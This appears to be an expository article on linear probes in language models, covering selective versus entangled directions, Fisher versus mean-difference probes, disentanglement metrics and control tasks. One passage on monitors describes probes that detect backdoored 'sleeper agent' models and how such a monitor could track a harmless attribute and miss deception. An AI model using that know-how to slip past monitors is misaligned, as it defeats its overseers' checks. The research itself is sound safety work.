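# Selective and entangled features in language models: how probes tell them apart and where the methods fail

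## What it means to call a direction selective or entangled

A direction is a vector in the space of a model's internal activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as positive sentiment or past tense. They call a direction selective if it tracks or controls only that concept, and entangled if it also tracks or controls others. The label depends on the test, and research groups use different tests, so the same direction can be called selective in one paper and entangled in another.

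### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a series of layers (Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model, has 32), each of which computes an update and adds it to the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the list at any layer is the token's starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. The list for one token at one layer is called the activation, or hidden state. It marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

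A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects texts with positive and negative labels, runs them through the model, saves the activation at a chosen layer (at the last token, or averaged over all tokens) and fits a classifier that predicts the label. The model's own weights stay as they were. A linear probe computes a score

s(h) = w · h + b,

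where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The weights w are the probe direction: the score rises as the activation moves along w and stays put as it moves at right angles to w. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the result depends on the classifier and the labelled dataset as well as on the model, so a high score is never a fact about the model alone.

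Researchers usually get the direction either from the weights of a trained logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for yes-or-no labels, or from the difference of class means. The difference of class means is the average activation of the positive texts minus the average activation of the negative ones, and it requires no training.

These two arrows generally point in different directions. The difference of means ignores how the activations spread out within each class, while a trained classifier uses that spread. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the ideal form of the classifier's direction as w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. Logistic regression finds this direction if the classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape and the data are plentiful. As a toy case, suppose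 activations had only two numbers. The classes differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second, and within each class the two numbers have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), while the formula gives (1, −0.8). Subtracting most of the second number improves the reading because it cancels noise in the first. But pushing activations along (1, −0.8) also lowers the second number, even though it is unrelated to sentiment.

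Sadeghi and Becker found something similar in real models. They built a series of directions running from the covariance-adjusted one to the difference of means and tested each on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all three, the direction that read the concept best differed from the one that changed the model's behaviour most, and steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output) worked better nearer the difference of means. The gap held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They computed the directions from the formula instead of training probes, so the result applies only roughly to logistic regression.

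### Why overlap between directions is expected

Treating a concept as a direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions and that a longer projection onto a direction means more of the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which every feature has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak version is so hard to refute that the survey questions whether it should be called a hypothesis. Another version, which the survey credits to Park and colleagues, makes separate claims about reading (a linear probe can measure the concept) and writing (adding a vector can change it). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis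 Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

Superposition is the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, showed that training can produce this arrangement in small artificial networks when most features are absent from most inputs, because some interference is then tolerable. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the interference with five features in two dimensions, with neighboring directions 72 degrees apart. If two neighboring features are both present at strength 1, projecting onto the first one's direction returns 1.31 instead of 1, since the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31.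 The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so in a space of thousands of dimensions the overlap between any two features can be slight.

How much the overlap harms a probe depends on which vectors overlap. An activation can be written as a sum of representation vectors aⱼ, each multiplied by the strength zⱼ of its feature. A probe bᵢ for feature i returns the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all features, and every term other than the i-th is interference. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give the example of "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors may lie close together. A probe can still read "cat" perfectly if it is perpendicular to the "happy" vector. A difference of means can't be chosen to be perpendicular. Where the two concepts are independent in the data, it lies along the "cat" vector and so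 picks up some "happy". A small angle between two concepts' representation vectors is therefore a reason to suspect entanglement, which the test has to confirm or rule out.

Some overlap may also serve a purpose. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where a model reuses dimensions for topics that almost never appear together (such as marine biology and abstract algebra), from structural interference, where related concepts share a subspace because the relation between them matters. Finding that a direction is entangled does not show which kind is responsible.

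### Three senses of "selective"

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used "selectivity" for a property of the probe. They worried that a flexible classifier might memorise which answer goes with each word, so they also trained the probe on a control task, in which every word had a random label, and subtracted its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points and a small neural network scored 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5, though their accuracy on the real task was almost the same. This control-task selectivity is still used, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) subtracts a control task for the same reason. But the calculation doesn't include a second concept, so a sentiment probe that relied heavily on formality could still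 score very well, since formality is not random either.

Readout selectivity is a property of a direction. It is the degree to which the direction's score depends on its target and not on other concepts when the target is held fixed. Holding the target fixed is the most important part of this definition, and Klein (2026) gives a short argument for it in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let the target T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it complains about the service, and let N be 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it complains about the food. Klein calls N a nuisance, meaning a distinct attribute that may be correlated with the target. Compare a score equal to T with a score equal to T + 0.5N. Under the second, reviews that praise the service score at least 1 and reviews that complain about it score at most 0.5. Both scores therefore rank every review that praises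 the service above every review that complains about it, even though the second score also changes with N when T is fixed.

The usual measure of such ranking is AUROC, the chance that a score places a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both scores have an AUROC of 1. Among reviews that praise the service, however, the first score predicts the verdict on the food with an AUROC of 0.5, and the second with an AUROC of 1. Decodability, which is how well a probe predicts its own concept, cannot show this difference.

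An intervention on an activation is causally selective if it changes the target concept and no other. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) notes in a footnote that it uses "selectivity" in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang. Its procedure edits one property in the activation, then uses separately trained probes to check whether the readings for the other properties have changed. If they have not, the intervention gets the maximum selectivity score of 1.

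Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measure selectivity by dividing the shift in the target concept by the summed shifts in all the other concepts. A score of 1 means the target moved as much as all the others combined, which is a fairly modest standard.

A direction can be selective in the readout sense but not in the causal sense. Mueller and colleagues studied features from sparse autoencoders in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. By correlational measures, most of the features they studied responded to a single concept, but raising the top feature for one concept often affected several unrelated concepts.

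Other papers use the term even more loosely. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) calls a single neuron selective for a concept if sorting sentences by the neuron's activation puts those with the concept near the top. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), steering is selective if it raises the share of words typical of the target class without raising the share typical of other classes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead uses "specificity", meaning the probability that a concept is present given that its feature is active. There is no agreed definition, and Canby and colleagues also found no generally accepted way to compare methods for editing a concept. To interpret a percentage of "selective directions", a reader needs to know which of these quantities the researchers computed and what they computed it on.

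### How a direction gets its label

Details vary, but the procedure behind such percentages generally runs like this.

1. Choose the concepts. The choice limits the verdict, because a direction can only turn out to be entangled with something on the list.
2. Collect text in which every example has a label for every concept. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar, which gave them exact labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area and let them set how strongly two concepts went together.
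3. Pick a model and a layer, save the activations, and fit one direction per concept by logistic regression or difference of means.
4. On text held back from the fitting, score every direction on every concept. The scores fill a square matrix with a row for each direction and a column for each concept; the diagonal holds each direction's score on its own concept.
5. Summarise the off-diagonal part of each row in one number, for example the largest entry or the average.
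6. Compare that number with a cut-off. Rows below it get the label "selective", the rest "entangled".
7. Report the percentage of rows with each label.

To build a causal version of the matrix, the researcher changes the activation along each row's direction and records how much each column's concept changes. A direction that works as intended has a high value on the diagonal and low values elsewhere in its row. In the readout version, the off-diagonal values should be at chance level, and Mueller and colleagues report that their probes met this standard.

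In an invented example, a sentiment probe scores AUROC 0.96 on sentiment, 0.52 on tense and 0.71 on formality. It separates texts by sentiment well but is close to chance on tense. The formality score means that, given one random formal text and one random informal text, the probe scores the formal one higher 71% of the time. (An AUROC of 0.29 would be just as informative, with the ranking reversed, so a careful analyst measures the distance from 0.5.) Judged by its largest off-target score, 0.71, the direction is entangled at a cut-off of 0.60 but selective at 0.75. The result also depends on whether the analyst uses the maximum or the average. The off-target scores average 0.615, so at a cut-off of 0.65 the direction would pass on its average and fail on its maximum.

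Whatever the cut-off, the 0.71 could also result from a correlation between formality and sentiment in the test set. Suppose that 71 percent of the formal texts are positive and only 29 percent of the informal ones. A probe that detected sentiment perfectly and did not respond to formality would then score exactly 0.71 on formality. The plain matrix therefore does not measure readout selectivity in the strict sense. Measuring it requires balancing the test set, or scoring formality separately among the positive texts and among the negative ones. Klein uses the second method and averages the two distances from 0.5.

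### Why the label matters

Readout selectivity matters most to people who build monitors. A monitor computes a direction's score while a model runs and raises an alarm when the score is high. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the input. Its direction was a difference of means between simple contrasting prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and it identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a monitor doesn't use the direction to steer the model, so causal selectivity doesn't matter, but the score could also track something harmless. A deception monitor that partly measured formality would flag legal letters and miss casual lies, and a test set in which the deceptive examples were also the formal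 ones would not reveal this. Klein warns that scores used for auditing or monitoring can carry information about attributes such as gender or religion and still pass accuracy checks.

Edits depend on causal selectivity. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along it. Both also change anything else that shares the direction. An engineer who ablates a "gender" direction to make a hiring model fairer needs to know whether the edit also removed knowledge of occupations. Similarly, when researchers delete a concept in an experiment and the model's answers change, they want to conclude that the model was using that concept. Canby and colleagues argue that this conclusion holds only if the edit did what it was meant to do. If the edit also damaged a correlated property, that damage may have changed the answers.

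## What theory says a probe can and cannot identify

### Why accuracy cannot settle selectivity

In Klein's restaurant example, the scores T and T + 0.5N both had an AUROC of 1. Any score T + aN with a between 0 and 1 also has an AUROC of 1, because it ranks every positive above every negative. But switching N while T stays the same changes the score by a, which can be close to zero or almost as large as the change from switching T.

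Accuracy starts to fall only when a reaches 1, where N counts as much as T. Above 1, negatives with N = 1 outrank positives with N = 0. If N is 1 in half of each class, a quarter of all positive-negative pairs are ranked wrongly and AUROC drops to 0.75. The drop nearly disappears in correlated data. If N is 1 in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, only 1% of the pairs are ranked wrongly (0.1 × 0.1), and AUROC is 0.99. Scoring by N alone would still give an AUROC of 0.90.

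Klein tests on the examples where T and N disagree, but treats this as a stress test rather than a measure of validity, because the score −N also ranks T perfectly on those examples. The test also cannot detect any a below 1, since all the positives then score 1 and all the negatives score a. To separate these scores, the researcher must compare examples with the same T, which requires labels for N.

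### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe can pass even that comparison and still be a bad direction to push along. The standard demonstration comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on recordings and are tempted to take a large weight as a sign that the signal sits in that channel. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this goes wrong. Put in terms of activations, their simplest case has two numbers,

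x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n,

where y is the target and n is something unrelated (a heartbeat in their version, formality in a language model). The best probe has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = y exactly. Its score contains no trace of n, so its readout selectivity is perfect.

Now steer with it. Adding t(1, −1) to the activation gives x₁ = y + n + t and x₂ = n − t. Since n is whatever x₂ holds, the push has lowered n by t, and since y is x₁ − x₂, it has raised y by 2t. An engineer who wanted more positive sentiment has also changed the formality. To change y alone, one must add a multiple of (1, 0). But (1, 0) makes a poor probe, because it reads y + n. Neither vector does both jobs. (Whether the change in n ever reaches the model's output depends on what the later layers compute from x₁ and x₂, which the algebra leaves open.)

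Haufe and colleagues call the vector that extracts a signal a filter, and the vector along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and its weights can't be separated into these two tasks. For a single score, they prove that the pattern is proportional to Σₕw, where w is the filter and Σₕ is the covariance of the activations. In the example, let y and n be uncorrelated, with variances 1 and v. Then Σₕ has the rows (1 + v, v) and (v, v), and multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives the correct pattern, (1, 0). The filter and pattern point in the same direction if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is hardly ever true of brain recordings, and we shouldn't expect it of activations either.

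In another of their cases, the classes differ only in the first channel, and the second channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the label. The best classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

The angle between two probes' weight vectors is therefore weak evidence about entanglement. In the two-number example, the probe for n is (0, 1) and its cosine with the other probe, (1, −1), is −0.71, even though the two readings are unrelated.

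### The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference

The two usual recipes for a probe direction correspond to these two roles. Write Δμ for the difference of class means and Σ for the covariance within the classes. Among all vectors w of length 1, the one with the largest gap between the average scores of the classes, w · Δμ, is the mean difference itself. A good classifier needs something else, a gap that is large relative to the spread of scores within each class:

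J(w) = (w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ Δμ, hence w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ. This is the Fisher discriminant, the covariance-adjusted direction of the previous section. Adding a charge for length, λ|w|², to the denominator changes the solution to

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the family along which Sadeghi and Becker compared probing with steering. At λ = 0 it gives the Fisher discriminant (if Σ has an inverse), and as λ grows Σ matters less and less, until only Δμ is left.

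In the earlier toy case of two numbers with a correlation of 0.8, if their variances within each class are 1, the formula gives the direction (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). If the classes are bell-shaped, we can also calculate the AUROC.

| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | (1, −0.80) | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 0.84 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 0.77 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.76 |

Each step down the table lowers accuracy and removes some of the unwanted push on the second number. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ, no score has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant, whose weights are Σ⁻¹Δμ. The mean difference Δμ is the discriminant's pattern, which is the covariance of all activations times the weights, up to scale. That covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of positives, and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹Δμ gives a multiple of Δμ. This is a theoretical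 reason to read with the Fisher discriminant and steer with the mean difference, and the steering results of Sadeghi and Becker mostly favor that choice.

The mean difference is a clean push only if the data are balanced, though. Suppose an activation is Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are the vectors for target and nuisance. Then

Δμ = u + (p₁ − p₀)v,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positives and negatives with N = 1. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean difference is u + 0.8v, and steering along it moves the nuisance nearly as far as the target. The Fisher discriminant can cancel v, because N still varies somewhat within each class. But it does so only if the other noise is small. If the noise is large, N is useful evidence about T in such data, and the best classifier keeps it.

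Activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often have fewer examples than that, so their estimate of Σ has no inverse. As λ shrinks, the family then approaches the part of Δμ that lies in directions where the training examples show no within-class spread. This vector differs from the Fisher discriminant. On the same data, a logistic probe trained without a penalty on large weights moves towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes.

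Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe the habit of steering with a probe's weights as a type mismatch. A probe is a rule that turns activations into numbers, so it belongs to what mathematicians call the dual space, and adding it to an activation makes sense only if the geometry is Euclidean. Their alternative applies to the final representation h, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. They define φ(h) as the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by those probabilities, and add the probe there:

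φ(h_new) = φ(h_old) + tw.

Park and colleagues prove that, of all representations to which the probe gives a chosen reading, the one their steering method produces changes the next-token distribution least. If the distribution also splits cleanly into the concept and everything else, the method changes everything else least. After "He is my", a push towards "female" should then move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The theorem assumes a probe that gives the right probability of the concept at every representation h, and Park and colleagues leave open how to find one. If the probe partly reads a nuisance feature, the method would steer towards a mixture of the concept and that feature.

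### Scores borrowed from representation learning

The related fields of disentangled and causal representation learning have worked on separating concepts for longer, mostly with networks trained on images. In this work, the researcher knows the K concepts z₁ … z_K that generated the data and measures how well the representation's L numbers, called codes, match them. In a language model, the codes can be neurons, sparse-autoencoder features or the scores of a set of probes, and the results mean different things in each case.

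A representation identifies the concepts if it recovers them up to some permitted change. The strictest common standard permits only reordering and rescaling, so each code corresponds to one concept, such as sentiment or tense. A looser standard permits any invertible linear mixture. Each code may then blend all the concepts, but a linear probe trained with labels can separate them.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) aims at the strict standard. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for causal representation learning, defines it as

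MCC = (1/K) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, c_π(i))|,

where π pairs each concept with a different code so as to make the sum as large as possible. Mueller and colleagues instead take the best code for each concept, which lets one code serve twice. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) also takes the best code, but replaces the correlation with the share of variance (R²) that a small neural network explains. The choice matters. Suppose one code correlates 0.9 with sentiment and 0.8 with formality, and the only other code correlates 0.3 with each. Strict pairing gives (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55 or (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60, so the MCC is 0.60. Reusing the best code gives 0.85, and the R² version gives about 0.73 if the relations are linear. The code that entangles sentiment with formality costs nothing extra under the last two.

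The DCI-ES framework breaks the question into parts. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, start from a matrix R whose entry Rᵢⱼ is the importance of code i for predicting concept j. The entries are never negative, and each column sums to 1. Its main scores are:

- Disentanglement, Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is row i of R rescaled to sum to 1. It equals 1 if code i matters for a single concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall D is an average that gives more weight to more important codes.
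- Completeness, Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ, which equals 1 if a single code carries concept j.
- Informativeness, Iⱼ = 1 minus the expected error in predicting concept j from all the codes together.
- Explicitness, Eⱼ = 1 − A / [½(κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]. To get it, one trains probes of increasing capacity κ and plots their loss ℓ on test data; A is the area between this curve and its lowest point. If the simplest probe already does as well as any, E is 1.

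Disentanglement comes closest to readout selectivity. Take a feature with importance 0.9 for one concept and 0.1 for another, with only those two on the list. Its score is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53.

That score is low for a feature with nine-tenths of its importance on one concept. Even a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores only 0.92. The score also depends on the number of concepts, which sets the base of the logarithm. For the nine-tenths feature, adding two concepts for which it has no importance raises the score to 0.77. The same cut-off therefore means different things in studies with different numbers of concepts.

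Perfect scores correspond to kinds of identification, provided that there are as many codes as concepts, the simplest probe is linear, and the importances are zero exactly where a code is unused. If D, C, I and E are all 1, the codes are the concepts up to order and sign. If only E is below 1, each code is still a one-to-one function of a single concept, though possibly a nonlinear one. If only I and E are 1, the codes may be a linear mixture of the concepts. Eastwood and colleagues point out that such a mixture can have the worst possible disentanglement, D = 0, even though a linear probe recovers every concept perfectly. So the individual neurons of a layer can be thoroughly entangled while good probe directions exist. Mueller and colleagues add that I = E = 1 guarantees nothing about steering, since the single code a researcher chooses to change may be a mixture.

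A high but imperfect score can be misleading. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual measures on artificial representations whose true structure they had fixed in advance. MCC fails when the concepts are correlated. An equal mixture of two concepts, z₁ + z₂, correlates with z₁ at √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the concepts. That is 0.71 for independent concepts but 0.95 at ρ = 0.8, even though the mixture is the same. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for a mixed representation as the correlation between the concepts becomes complete.

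The disentanglement score has different problems. It falls close to zero under moderate mixing, and for linearly mixed codes it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of codes per concept went from 1.5 to 10, even though the codes were just as mixed. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which have far more features than researchers have concepts to test. Pure noise can also score well on MCC, because the best of many random codes will match a concept by luck. For L codes and n examples, the expected score grows roughly as √(2 log L / n), which is 0.24 for 4,096 codes and 300 texts. A set of supervised probes, one per concept, has few codes and so largely avoids the noise problem, but it is still affected by correlated concepts. R² was the most reliable metric in these tests, but it can't detect mixing, so it can't be used to measure selectivity.

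### What unlabelled data cannot identify

All these scores need labelled concepts to compare against. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning without labels is difficult in principle. If two or more independent factors z generate the data, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet almost everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

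The simplest case is two independent factors with standard normal distributions. Rotating them by 45 degrees, to (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, gives two new factors that are also independent and standard normal. For other distributions, one can transform each factor to a normal distribution, rotate, and then reverse the transformation. The rotated factors account for every observation as well as the originals do. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other, and it is impossible to tell from unlabelled data alone which set is correct.

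The theorem covers arbitrary data sets with independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold for dependent ones. Real data may have structure that favours one answer. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may naturally converge on the right factors, and proposes using explicit labels, implicit supervision or inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others). These preferences have to suit both the data and the method. Known cases where the factors can be identified include linear mixtures of factors that do not follow a bell curve, data with a time order, interventions that change few factors at once, and pairs of examples that differ in only some factors. The theorem has some practical relevance. Across more than 12,000 trained image models, Locatello and colleagues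 found that the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels.

Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, so they rely on the assumption that the true features are sparse to get around the impossibility result. The result doesn't apply to a probe, because its labels specify which examples are positive, and this rules out the rotated alternative.

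Even with labels, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together in the data unless it makes further assumptions, because both concepts have the same labels. Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, a couple of examples in which one concept occurs without the other are enough to separate them. A probe trained on noisy activations will need many more.

The labels also determine the probe's scores on the training data without determining its weight vector. In the earlier example, x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n. If n is zero in all the training texts, say because they are all equally formal, then x₂ is always zero and every weight vector (1, c) reads y perfectly. Once n varies, the score becomes y + (1 + c)n and only c = −1 still works, but the training data and test sets of the same kind give no reason to prefer that value. With a few hundred examples in a space of several thousand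 dimensions, there are always directions along which the weights can change without changing any training score. Such changes do affect the probe's scores on new kinds of text and the results of steering the model along the vector.

### Which directions become linearly readable

The training objective partly explains why language models have readable directions. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a theoretical analysis by Jiang and colleagues (2024) in which the softmax function (which turns a model's output scores into probabilities) and the cross-entropy loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) together favour linear structure in the representation used for prediction. The survey also cites evidence that models tend to encode facts linearly when the subject and object often occur together in the training text, but not when they rarely do.

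*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates what a model gains by tracking one particular variable. With probability ρ the next answer in a text is the true one, and otherwise it is a random pick from a set of possible answers. A model that has access to the truth variable can be certain in the first case and spread its bets in the second. As the set of answers grows, the loss it saves per answer tends to

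−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The entropy of whether a text is truthful, in natural logarithms, is 0.69 if half the texts are truthful and 0.06 if 99% are. A model trained on a corpus with almost no falsehood would gain little from representing truth separately.

The 2026 paper *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* generalizes this reasoning. When a model must pass its features through a low-dimensional space, training preserves the directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest setting, where the directions are perpendicular, the product of their frequency and usefulness determines which survive. The paper reports that the predicted directions were the most linearly readable in synthetic tasks, trained transformers and pretrained language models, and the most effective and selective for steering in the controlled settings.

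Outside the perpendicular case, the rule identifies only a subspace, not individual directions within it. It does so after whitening, a rescaling that evens out the spread of the data, and its prediction is the same for any choice of axes inside the subspace. So the theory can predict that sentiment and formality will be readable somewhere in a given plane, but it gives no reason to expect the model to represent them on separate axes there. To call one direction in the plane "sentiment", a researcher needs labels to find it and a test to check that it doesn't track formality as well.

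## Tests with random labels, arbitrary concepts and reworded prompts

Labels determine a probe's scores on its training texts, but its direction also depends on the classifier, the wording of the texts and the fitting method. It therefore helps to know how much of a direction comes from the target concept before asking whether it is free of other concepts. To find out, researchers change something that should affect the score, such as the labels, and check whether it drops sharply. Or they change something irrelevant to the concept, such as the phrasing of a prompt, and check whether the score stays about the same.

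### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 sentences. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes the activation for one word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as plural noun.

1. Train the probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often the real tags occur. "Dog" might become an adverb. The word keeps this tag everywhere, whatever the context.
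3. Train a fresh probe of the same kind on the same activations with the random tags, and measure its accuracy on the same held-out sentences.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

Because each word's tag is random, the probe can predict it only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. On words that were not in its training data, the probe can do no better than chance.

The neural network's difference was only 4.5 points, against 26.0 for the linear probe, because it also did well on the random tags. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units, it could memorise the tags assigned to most words, so its extra tenth of a point on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real task by that tenth of a point and raised the difference to 16.6. Dropout, the usual remedy, which switches off random inputs during training, did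 not reliably help. On a second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the large network did slightly better with random answers than with real ones, 93.0 against 92.3.

The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. Tagging accuracy is higher from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2 to 96.6, but it exceeds accuracy on the control by only 26.0 points for the first layer, compared with 31.4 for the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If so, a probe there may partly be identifying the word and assigning its usual tag.

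### Objections to the control

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction behind all this. They define the goal of probing as estimating I(T;R), the mutual information between the label T and the activation R, which is the amount by which seeing R reduces uncertainty about T. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on it:

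I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces random labels with a control function c, which degrades the activation R. The function it uses discards the context and keeps only the identity of the word. The gain, I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)), is how much more information the original activation carries about the linguistic property T than the degraded one does. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT's activations beat this control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations they beat it in every language, but by at most 12%.

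Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under their own theory, if every sentence has its own activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that has computed a sentence's grammatical structure from one that has only stored its words. People who fit linear probes want to know how easily a property can be extracted, which mutual information doesn't measure.

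Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting the probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL.

The last term is the distance between the probe's predictions and the true probabilities. As Hewitt and Liang had argued, a low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that fits well. Subtracting the loss on either the control task or the control function leaves the same kind of error, which is the probe's misfit on the real task minus its misfit on the control. With perfect randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

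The experiments support the near-equivalence of the two criteria less well than the algebra does. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion (0.06 to 0.18). Belinkov reports the near-equivalence as both theoretical and empirical. But two criteria with a correlation of 0.16 will often lead to different choices of probe. In addition, the derivation compares losses, whereas Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracies.

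Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reported a more damaging result in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that puts a trained prefix before the text and reads the answer from the model's own next-token prediction, so it needs no separate classifier. They ran the tagging control on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

| Method | Real tags, GPT-2 | Random tags, GPT-2 | Difference | Random tags, random weights |
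|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| Small neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |

Prompting is the least selective method on the control task. Yet on the random-weight model it could barely learn the real tags either. It scored 13.1, compared with 12.6 for always guessing the most common tag and 47.9 for the neural network. By that test, prompting learns the least on its own. The two tests disagree because control accuracy was supposed to depend only on the probe, but the last column shows that it also depends on the activations. Training the language model makes words easier to identify, which helps any method that has to look up a memorised tag.

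Belinkov adds that the control suits properties of words and is hard to extend to sentences. If each sentence occurs only once and gets a random label, nothing a probe memorises in training will help it on the test set. Its control accuracy will be about chance however flexible it is, so subtracting that from its ordinary accuracy provides no extra information.

### What current studies do with it

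*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) uses control-task selectivity as its main outcome for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, in ten models. The probes predict human ratings, and the control shuffles those ratings among the words. Each word contributes one activation vector, so no word appears in both training and test data, and memorising the ratings doesn't help on the test data. The control therefore measures overfitting. Its R² (share of variance explained) ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity is the probe's R² minus the control's, so a negative control R² raises it. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.40 and a control R² of −0.20 would have a selectivity of 0.60.

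The subtraction sometimes changed which layer scored best. In the five encoder models, which read text in both directions, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 30% of cases by raw R² but in 7% by selectivity. Tikhomirova and Wulff also compared activations extracted from the word alone, from a fixed question about it, and averaged over 50 sentences. The choice of extraction method made about as much difference as the choice of model.

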